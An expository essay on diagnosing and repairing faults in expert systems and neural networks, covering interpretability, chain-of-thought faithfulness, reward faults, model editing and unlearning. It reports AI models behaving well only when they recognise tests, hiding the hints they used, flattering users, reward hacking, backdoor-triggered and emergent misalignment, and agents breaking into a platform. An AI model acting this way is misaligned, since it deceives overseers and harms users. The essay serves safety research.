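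Late in 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes starting from a practical problem, trying the simplest methods first, and measuring success on a task defined without reference to interpretability. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that full understanding "hasn't really panned out", and that he doesn't expect interpretability to provide robust guarantees.

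The team's main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well because it recognised them. When researchers computed a direction in the model's internal activity that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

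This is strong evidence that access to a network's internals can matter in practice, because the ordinary tests had given a false result. But the correction was only partial, so 8% may not be the true rate either. It also required someone to suspect a specific problem and know which direction to compute. SAEs, which might have supplied a cleaner direction, did no better than the simple method.

One critic of the change argued in the comments on the post that researchers can seldom say in advance what an important discovery will be good for, and that Newton could not have justified mechanics by its applications. The team accepts that this may be true but thinks too many of its colleagues already prefer curiosity-driven work. If the critic is right, a general theory of what networks learn could still emerge, and the poor results so far would be weak evidence about its eventual value for diagnosis.

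### Words a network is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a new tool, the Jacobian lens. It takes in the activity at one layer and gives out a ranked list of words. To build it, the Anthropic researchers measured how a small change in the activity $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

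$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The method multiplies the current activity by $J_\ell$, then applies the network's usual conversion from final activity to words. This gives the words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. The older logit lens omits $J_\ell$, so it works poorly in earlier layers, which encode information differently from the final layer.

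In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while internally working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the text. In another test, the model picked a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the model's internal activity with a rugby component of equal size, the model named rugby. In a wider test of such swaps, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

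A further experiment shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. Researchers often represent a concept by averaging a network's activity when it is about to discuss that concept. Gurnee and colleagues split each average into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The part within the lens accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in only 5%. An engineer who took the whole average as the network's idea of soccer would be looking mostly at activity that has little effect on what the model reports.

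The lens also worked on two models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited biases in its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that was inclined to write malicious code. These words would make an auditor suspicious, but someone who already knows what the models were trained to do can interpret them much more easily.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The activity it can express accounts for at most 10% of the total variation. According to Anthropic, this activity is important for complex reasoning but not for fluent speech, grammar or the recall of simple facts. A model that had learned a wrong date could therefore repeat it with nothing unusual appearing in the lens's output.

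### A list of parts and their jobs

De Kleer and Williams diagnosed a circuit with five agreed components, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, and Smith and colleagues doubt whether there is a single true set to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The Jacobian lens has a related problem because it has more word directions than the activity has dimensions. The same activity can therefore be broken down into words in many ways, and the researchers have to choose how many words to allow.

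Better tools might supply the list, but they would still describe only what each part does. As with the faulty unit D, someone could use an accurate description to diagnose a fault only if they also knew what the part should do.

Gemma's error with the random numbers raises the same difficulty in a real network. A tool might find one feature that represents the name "max" and another that represents the arithmetic, and show that the first had more influence on the output than the second. Relying on names is usually sensible, because most programmers choose accurate ones. Someone would have to specify how much a name should count when the code contradicts it before they could call either feature faulty.

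## What reasoning transcripts and training records reveal

Engineers can look for the cause of a fault in the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. They can also check the records developers keep of the data and scoring methods they used in training. Neither requires a list of the network's features.

### Why written reasoning differs from a trace

Written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, can look just like an expert system's explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

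A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the written 13 can influence the final 30. But the whole prompt also remains in the input, and the model does a great deal of unwritten computation for each token. If the prompt includes the false statement "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may write the same correct steps but copy 32 as its answer, without mentioning where the number came from.

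A chain of thought can leave out the cause of a model's conclusion because it is text the model generates and then uses as input, rather than a record of the computation. MYCIN could reach a conclusion only through the rules recorded in its trace, so the trace couldn't leave out the cause.

A reasoning transcript can also contain errors that had no effect on the answer. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16 cm. It then adds the correct length, 13 cm, to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter, so an engineer who corrected the 16 would not have repaired anything.

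Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if changing a step would change the answer, the answer really depends on the steps, and the steps include every factor that mattered. They also ask for sound reasoning, though less strictly, since a model can reason badly. Soundness is the wrong requirement for diagnosis. TEIRESIAS, for example, was useful because it showed experts the rules MYCIN had actually applied, including any bad ones.

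Researchers use chains of thought to find faults. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique. It classified 18.6% of them as using methods that rely on the chain of thought as an account of a model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a chain of thought leaves out a known cause, which they planted as a hint in a multiple-choice question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their experiment and repeats it on more models. The procedure has four steps:

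1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might be an expert's opinion, or a claim that the model chose this answer before.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, in 39%. Chen and colleagues then tried more reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write replies that get a high score. The reasoning mentioned hints modestly more often at first, but the gains soon levelled off. The score depended on the final answer, so reasoning that left out the hint could score just as well. When such training led a model to exploit hints for a higher score, its reasoning mentioned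 them less than 2% of the time.

Developers can instead train the explanations directly, but the benefit may be narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They had more success training models on the results of their experiments with prompts. The models became better at predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, even in a kind of test they had not been trained on.

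Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer to the hinted one. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. The type of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%.

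DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new scoring used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second scoring method, which began with a keyword search, gave 94.8% for the same replies. Comparisons between models therefore mean little unless the hints and scoring are the same.

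The answers that users see were much less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought and 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

These tests may overstate the problem, because reasoning can be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes an experiment that sampled each model's reasoning many times. When given a hint attributed to a professor, one small model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 samples close to 90% of the time. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for two other kinds of hint. So engineers can sometimes find a cause that the reasoning left out by rerunning the model, but not reliably.

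Omissions also occur when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for them using pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. A model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a general tendency to answer yes would explain both answers better. Karvonen and colleagues also found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought.

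### When the model needs the text

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes a more favourable view. It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad rather than a narrative. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write anything beside the answer, but someone who has to work out 4,817 × 3,962 on paper will write down the intermediate results.

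The evidence mostly supports this comparison. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can test whether the reasoning text matters by inserting an error and checking whether it affects what follows, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does.

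*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on difficult problems, but a model could write a clear and complete argument for an answer it had reached in another way.

Newer models may need written reasoning less. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer what a model did, and why, from its reasoning and actions.

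OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the measurement. A second model reads the first model's chain of thought and answers a question about the first model, such as whether a hint changed its answer or which steps it took to solve a problem. Researchers then compare the second model's replies with the known facts.

Astra's chains of thought were less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because they were shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out evidence the observer needed. The difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote more. It remained in a test on health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, because Astra's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers, though, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. The observer in these tests was Sol, which may be better at interpreting reasoning like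 its own.

OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. If this trend continues, transcripts will become less useful for diagnosis as models improve.

For now, investigators depend on reasoning transcripts. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR inferred the agents' motives from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to check whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs. Transcripts of the incident can't show this, because they begin after training has shaped the model.

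### Tracing an output to the training data

The most direct way to test a suspected cause in training is to remove it, train again and compare the results. Sheshadri and colleagues did this on a small scale when they corrected the examples that had taught their models to write the user's next message. But nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for each of its millions of training examples.

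An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example without retraining. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the error on training example $z$ when the network has weights $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average error over all $n$ examples. Let $f$ be the output under investigation, such as the probability of a particular reply. Removing $z$ changes $f$ by approximately

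$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the slope of the error on $z$, which measures how hard this example pulls on each weight. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel out, so removing one leaves a small imbalance.
- $H$ is the curvature of the average error, which measures how strongly the examples together resist a change in the weights. Its inverse turns the imbalance into a movement of the weights.
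- $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ is how much the output changes as the weights move.

Suppose a system with a single weight learns a boiler's temperature limit from ten examples. Nine give 180 degrees, and one gives 280 because of a typing error. If the error on each example is half the squared difference, the system learns the average, 190. The slope for the mistaken example is 190 − 280 = −90, and both $H$ and $\nabla f$ are 1, so the formula predicts that removing the example would lower the limit by 9 degrees. Retraining without the example lowers it by 10, to 180.

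If two of the ten examples mistakenly give 280, the system learns a limit of 200 degrees. The formula predicts that removing the mistakes will lower the limit by 8 degrees each, or 16 in total, but retraining without them lowers it by 20. The estimates are too small because $H$ still includes the contribution of the examples that the engineer wants to remove. This error grows with the number of examples removed.

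Large networks introduce further errors. For a billion weights, $H$ has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Developers often stop training before the average error reaches a minimum, so the pulls don't cancel. A network can also reach a low error with many different sets of weights. Retraining with the examples in another order may lead to a distant set, but the formula covers only small changes to the present weights. A high influence score is therefore a good reason to examine an example, but only retraining can confirm that it mattered.

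The formula also assumes a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new ones. So when engineers suspect that this stage of training caused a problem, they usually examine the rewards, the scores that the model's replies receive.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

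OpenAI combines several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It also changed the use of memory and added more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

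Here is a made-up example of how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Starting from the main reward alone, two changes that each shifted 20% of the total to users' ratings would pass when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering reply score higher.

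OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it launched the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as would be expected if it was too eager to please. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour, but not that the users' ratings did. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings while keeping everything else the same. Even that experiment could mislead. In the made-up example, the fault needs both changes, so undoing either one fixes it, and engineers who undid only one would blame that change alone.

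### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a less serious fault much further. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, mostly in metaphors. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and staff looked for where it was most common.

The "Nerdy" personality that users could choose for ChatGPT accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Staff then compared outputs that the model had written for the same task during training, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward that encouraged the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs containing those words.

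This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere. Staff found that during training, goblin mentions increased by almost the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them. OpenAI thinks later training strengthened the habit by reusing the model's own outputs as examples. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

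The investigation resembled the diagnosis of a theory-based system, because the designers had stated the reward's purpose. They wanted it to encourage a playful style, so they could see that a preference for goblins was a mistake. The paired outputs are strong evidence of what the reward favoured. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, because OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data without reporting that it had tested each change separately.

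OpenAI also found the cause too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Staff knew which reward had started the habit and which examples might have passed it on, but not which weights or features produced it. For Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

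## Repair: editing rules and editing weights

The instruction that OpenAI added to Codex suppressed the references to goblins but left the habit in the model's weights. When the fault is a mistaken piece of knowledge, a repair has to change both the mistake and whatever follows from it. For example, if an engineer corrects a boiler's temperature limit from 280 degrees to 180, the alarm and the inspection schedule need to change too, but the rules about pressure do not.

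After someone changes a rule, the system usually derives the consequences automatically, including some that nobody wanted, whereas changing a neural network's weights may not produce even the consequences that people want.

### XCON and its thousands of rules

In 1978 Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, began a project with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University to check customers' orders automatically. DEC's VAX computer typically had about 90 components. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. The project produced R1, later called XCON, an expert system that corrected each order and drew diagrams showing where the parts should go.

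DEC had already tried three times to automate this job. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) attributes those failures partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to understand how the pieces of a program interacted and to change them. With XCON, DEC could organise repairs by type of fault. A group sorted the reported problems into wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order itself, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. A specific person was responsible for fixing each type except the misunderstandings. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and more accurately than people had.

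But it needed a lot of work. It grew from about 750 rules in the 1980 prototype to about 3,500 by 1986, and by then DEC had put more than 50 person-years into it. Of 2,500 added rules, about half refined what the system already did, 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the task to jobs such as laying out cables. So about half of these additions were for new products and duties, which would have required changes to any kind of system.

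Maintaining XCON took training, even though its rules were readable. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that most of DEC's first maintenance group were engineers with no AI expertise, and that none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

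By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

DEC therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. In *The Taming of R1* (1986), van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott explain that RIME divides the work into separate areas and gives each rule a stated role, such as proposing a step, rejecting a proposed step or carrying one out. In XCON, a maintainer had to infer each rule's role from its conditions, much as Clancey had to infer MYCIN's strategy from the order of its premises. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor describe this as a general problem of large rule bases, whose rules are hard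 to understand and modify because nobody has properly specified what each one is for.

Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so their paper can't show how much work RIME eventually saved. But DEC's decision to rewrite a successful system is good evidence that readable rules had not been enough.

### How a local change spreads

Three made-up rules in the style of XCON show why a small change can be hard to make safely:

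- Slot rule: a disk controller takes up one slot.
- Cabinet rule: if the cards need more than six slots, add a second cabinet.
- Power rule: if there is a second cabinet, add a second power supply.

An order has one disk controller and five other cards. Each of the six needs one slot, so one cabinet and one power supply are enough. DEC then releases a thicker controller, and an engineer changes "one slot" to "two slots" in the slot rule. The same order now needs seven slots, so it gets a second cabinet and a second power supply.

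The engineer wants the second cabinet, because the cards no longer fit in one. The second power supply may be a mistake. Perhaps whoever wrote the power rule assumed that a second cabinet would always hold disk drives, which use a lot of power, but this one holds a single card. The engineer's edit was correct, but it may have exposed a fault in a rule that doesn't mention controllers or slots.

The power rule doesn't include its design rationale, so the reliable way to check edits is to rerun old orders after each one and have somebody judge every configuration that changes. With a dozen edits a day, there are many configurations to judge.

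### Finding contradictions and choosing what to give up

A consistency checker examines rules before anyone runs them. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes one for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on cancer treatment. The checker looked for rules that gave different conclusions in the same situation, rules that repeated others, and combinations of conditions that no rule covered.

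Comparing rules in pairs is practical even for XCON, whose 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. But some contradictions appear only when several rules are applied in sequence. Suppose one rule concludes B from A, another concludes C from B, and a third concludes "not C" from A. No two rules conflict, but all three together produce a contradiction whenever A is true. To find every such case, a checker may have to consider combinations of facts, and 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

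A consistency checker would also find no errors in the slot, cabinet and power rules, because they don't contradict each other, even when they lead to an unnecessary power supply.

When a checker does find a contradiction, somebody has to decide what to give up. For example, a system might hold these beliefs about a boiler:

- The relief valve opens whenever the pressure is above 10 bar.
- The pressure is 11 bar.

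The system concludes that the valve is open, but an inspector finds it closed. If the inspector is right, at least one of the two beliefs behind the conclusion is false, but logic doesn't determine which. The two beliefs form a conflict set in Reiter's sense, and giving up either one removes the contradiction.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the standard theory of such changes in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Let $K$ be everything the system believes, including all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and let $p$ be the new information. The revised set of beliefs is

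$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

The system first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply "not $p$", then adds $p$ and everything that follows from $p$ and the remaining beliefs. The theory requires the system to accept $p$, to stay consistent if $p$ is consistent, and not to give up beliefs unnecessarily. Many revisions meet these requirements. The choice among them depends on a ranking of which beliefs the system should give up first, and that ranking has to come from outside the theory, for example from the failure rates of pressure gauges and relief valves.

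Once someone has made the choice, a program can update the consequences. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that records the reasons for each conclusion. If the alarm is on only because the pressure is 11 bar, withdrawing that belief turns the alarm off. If the temperature is also past its limit, the alarm stays on. Neural networks have no comparable record of which answers depend on which facts.

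### Cyc and its contexts

Cyc tested hand-entered knowledge on a far larger scale. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give a computer the common sense that people rarely write down, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. In *CYC* (1995), he reported about a million hand-entered axioms and 100 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's later history, *Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

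This works out to less than $7 per assertion, which seems cheap. Rereading every assertion once, at one minute each, would still take about 280 person-years.

At this size, contradictions are practically certain, and in classical logic a single contradiction allows a system to prove anything. Lenat's team gave up on making the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts, called microtheories, each of which only had to be internally consistent. For example, Dracula is a vampire in the context of Bram Stoker's novel, but there are no vampires in the context of the everyday world. To answer a question about the novel, the system uses the novel's context and any more general contexts from which it inherits, so it never combines the two statements.

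Contexts also limit the effects of a repair. An engineer can correct the pressure limit for one model of boiler without changing the limits for others. But somebody has to put each assertion in the right context. An error in a general context spreads to every context that inherits from it, and a correction made in too narrow a context leaves the error in place elsewhere. If two contradictory statements are meant to describe the same boiler, putting them in separate contexts doesn't settle which is true.

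### Writing a fact into the weights

A trained network doesn't store facts as sentences that an engineer could correct. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for changing one fact by changing one matrix of weights. In their best-known example, the edit makes the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

ROME treats the matrix as a memory. Given an activity pattern that represents a subject, called a key, the matrix produces another pattern, called a value, that carries information about the subject to later layers. The edited matrix is

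$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

- $W$ is the original matrix, and $W'$ is the edited one.
- $k$ is the key, the activity that enters the matrix when the network has just read "Eiffel Tower".
- $Wk$ is the value that the matrix currently produces, which leads to "Paris".
- $v$ is the desired value. Gradient descent finds it by searching for a value that makes the network answer "Rome".
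- $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over a large sample of ordinary text. It records which parts of the input are usually active, and which are active together.
- The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, because the fraction becomes $v - Wk$. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

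so the fraction measures how much of the edit reaches a different subject.

Suppose each key has only two numbers, and the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 1). If $C$ treated the two inputs equally, a subject with the key (1, 0) would receive half of the change. But suppose the first input is much more active in ordinary text, so that $C$ has 100 for the first input, 1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. The key (1, 0) then receives only about 1% of the change. ROME protects common subjects by mostly changing the weights on inputs that are seldom active in ordinary text, but a rare subject with the key (0, 1) therefore receives 99% of the change.

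The formula therefore describes exactly what happens at one matrix, but not what later layers do with the new value or whether the network stores related facts elsewhere. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction. A network edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" may omit the tower when asked for landmarks in Rome.

They chose where to edit by a form of activation patching, which showed that certain middle layers mattered most for recalling facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the size of a layer's patching effect predicted almost nothing about how well an edit at that layer would work. An engineer can thus change a fact by editing a layer that diagnosis did not identify, much as a change to C could compensate for the fault in D in the boiler network.

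### Implied facts and repeated edits

Researchers test whether a network applies an edit consistently by asking questions that depend on the new fact without stating it. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to "Who is the British prime minister married to?" should change too. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues found that edited networks usually recalled the new fact but did badly on questions that combined it with other facts.

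Cohen, Biran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The best method in their comparison was to state the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a network can reason from a sentence it reads, whereas an edit to its weights is chosen only to produce one answer.

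Repeated edits cause a different kind of damage. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made successive edits with ROME and a related method. The networks gradually forgot earlier edits and lost some of their other abilities, then suddenly broke down.

A single ROME edit sometimes ruined a network. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the code. The formula uses the same key $k$ throughout, but the program used an average over several contexts in some places and the key from a single prompt in others. When they used one version consistently, these sudden collapses stopped. They could find this fault because they had a formula to compare the program with, but they had no such formula for the network's knowledge.

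Later methods try to protect existing knowledge more strictly. *AlphaEdit* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, restricts each change to directions that have almost no effect on a large sample of stored keys. It can make many more edits than earlier methods before performance drops, but the protection still depends on what the sample contains.

The published success rates should also be read with caution. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Yang and colleagues, tested editing methods on ordinary question answering and found an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Many of the earlier tests fed the network the correct answer one token at a time and checked only whether it could predict the next token, so a network that would have gone wrong at the first word could still get credit for the rest. When Yang and colleagues made edits in sequence, existing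 methods failed badly after 1,000 edits, about a third of the number of XCON rules that changed each year.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove some of a network's knowledge, such as private information or instructions for making weapons. The theory of belief revision has a similar operation, $K \div p$, which illustrates the main difficulty. Deleting the sentence "the valve is shut" achieves nothing if the remaining beliefs still imply it.

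Networks often retain information they appear to have lost. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues studied models from which a leading method had supposedly removed hazardous knowledge. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned and tested them on other unlearned facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The retraining did not contain the answers, so the information must still have been in the weights.

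Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision, but 83% after rounding to four bits. Unlearning that tries to preserve a model's other abilities changes the weights only slightly, so rounding can return many of them to their old values. Trying to preserve those abilities therefore makes the fault harder to remove.

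The most robust results so far come from leaving the knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material about biological threats before they trained language models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to put the knowledge back, and the filtering caused little apparent loss of other abilities. But the models could still use such information if it appeared in a prompt. Filtering also doesn't repair an existing network, because it requires training a new one.

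### Emergent misalignment, from symptom to repair

Many faults are bad patterns of behaviour rather than wrong facts. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one that Betley and colleagues produced by accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some said that AI should enslave humans, for instance, and others gave dangerous advice.

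Betley and colleagues looked for the cause by varying the training data. Training on secure code did not produce the behaviour. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user said it was for a computer security class. The flawed code therefore produced the behaviour only when the assistant appeared to be deceiving its user.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activity before and after the bad training, and listed the features that had become more active. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models made them behave better.

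This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, partly because the researchers had a sound version of the model for comparison. They suggest that the network had already learned many kinds of character from its original training data. In their view, further training on flawed code, with no excuse for the flaws, made the network more likely to act as a villain with opinions about much more than code.

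Wang and colleagues repaired the misaligned model by training it on secure code. After 30 steps, which used only 120 examples, its measured misalignment had fallen to zero. This narrow correction affected the model's behavior as broadly as the original fault had. That is hard to imagine in a rule-based system, where fixing a rule about code would not normally change an answer about human freedom.

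But a score of zero on a test is not enough to meet the definition of repair. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The model's other answers were also misaligned only when the trigger was present, so testing without it would not have revealed the problem.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a more realistic example of an incomplete repair. A model had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during the original training that cheating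 was acceptable also worked better, and seems to have stopped it from associating cheating with bad character.

### Repair by automated search

Researchers have begun to let AI agents search for repairs. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton reported in *A3* that an agent had reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this approach on ten faults, including deception, making unsupported claims, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

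Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the program and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score, shared the result with the other agents and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five tests of the fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved,

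$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across the tests, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests.

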